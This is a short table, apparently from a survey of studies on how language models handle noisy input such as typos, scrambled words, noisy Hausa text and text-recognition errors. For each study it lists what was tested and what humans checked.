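| Zhao and colleagues | Four kinds of task, including translation | Whether the typos looked natural |
| Wei and colleagues | Processed scrambled words | Nothing |
| Wali and Nisioi | Translated noisy Hausa, among other tasks | Whether 500 automatic corrections of the Hausa were right |
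| *Hy-MT3*, image translation | Translated text with recognition errors | Nothing in this test |
| Liu and colleagues | Answered questions and followed instructions | Meaning, key information and readability of the misspelled prompts |
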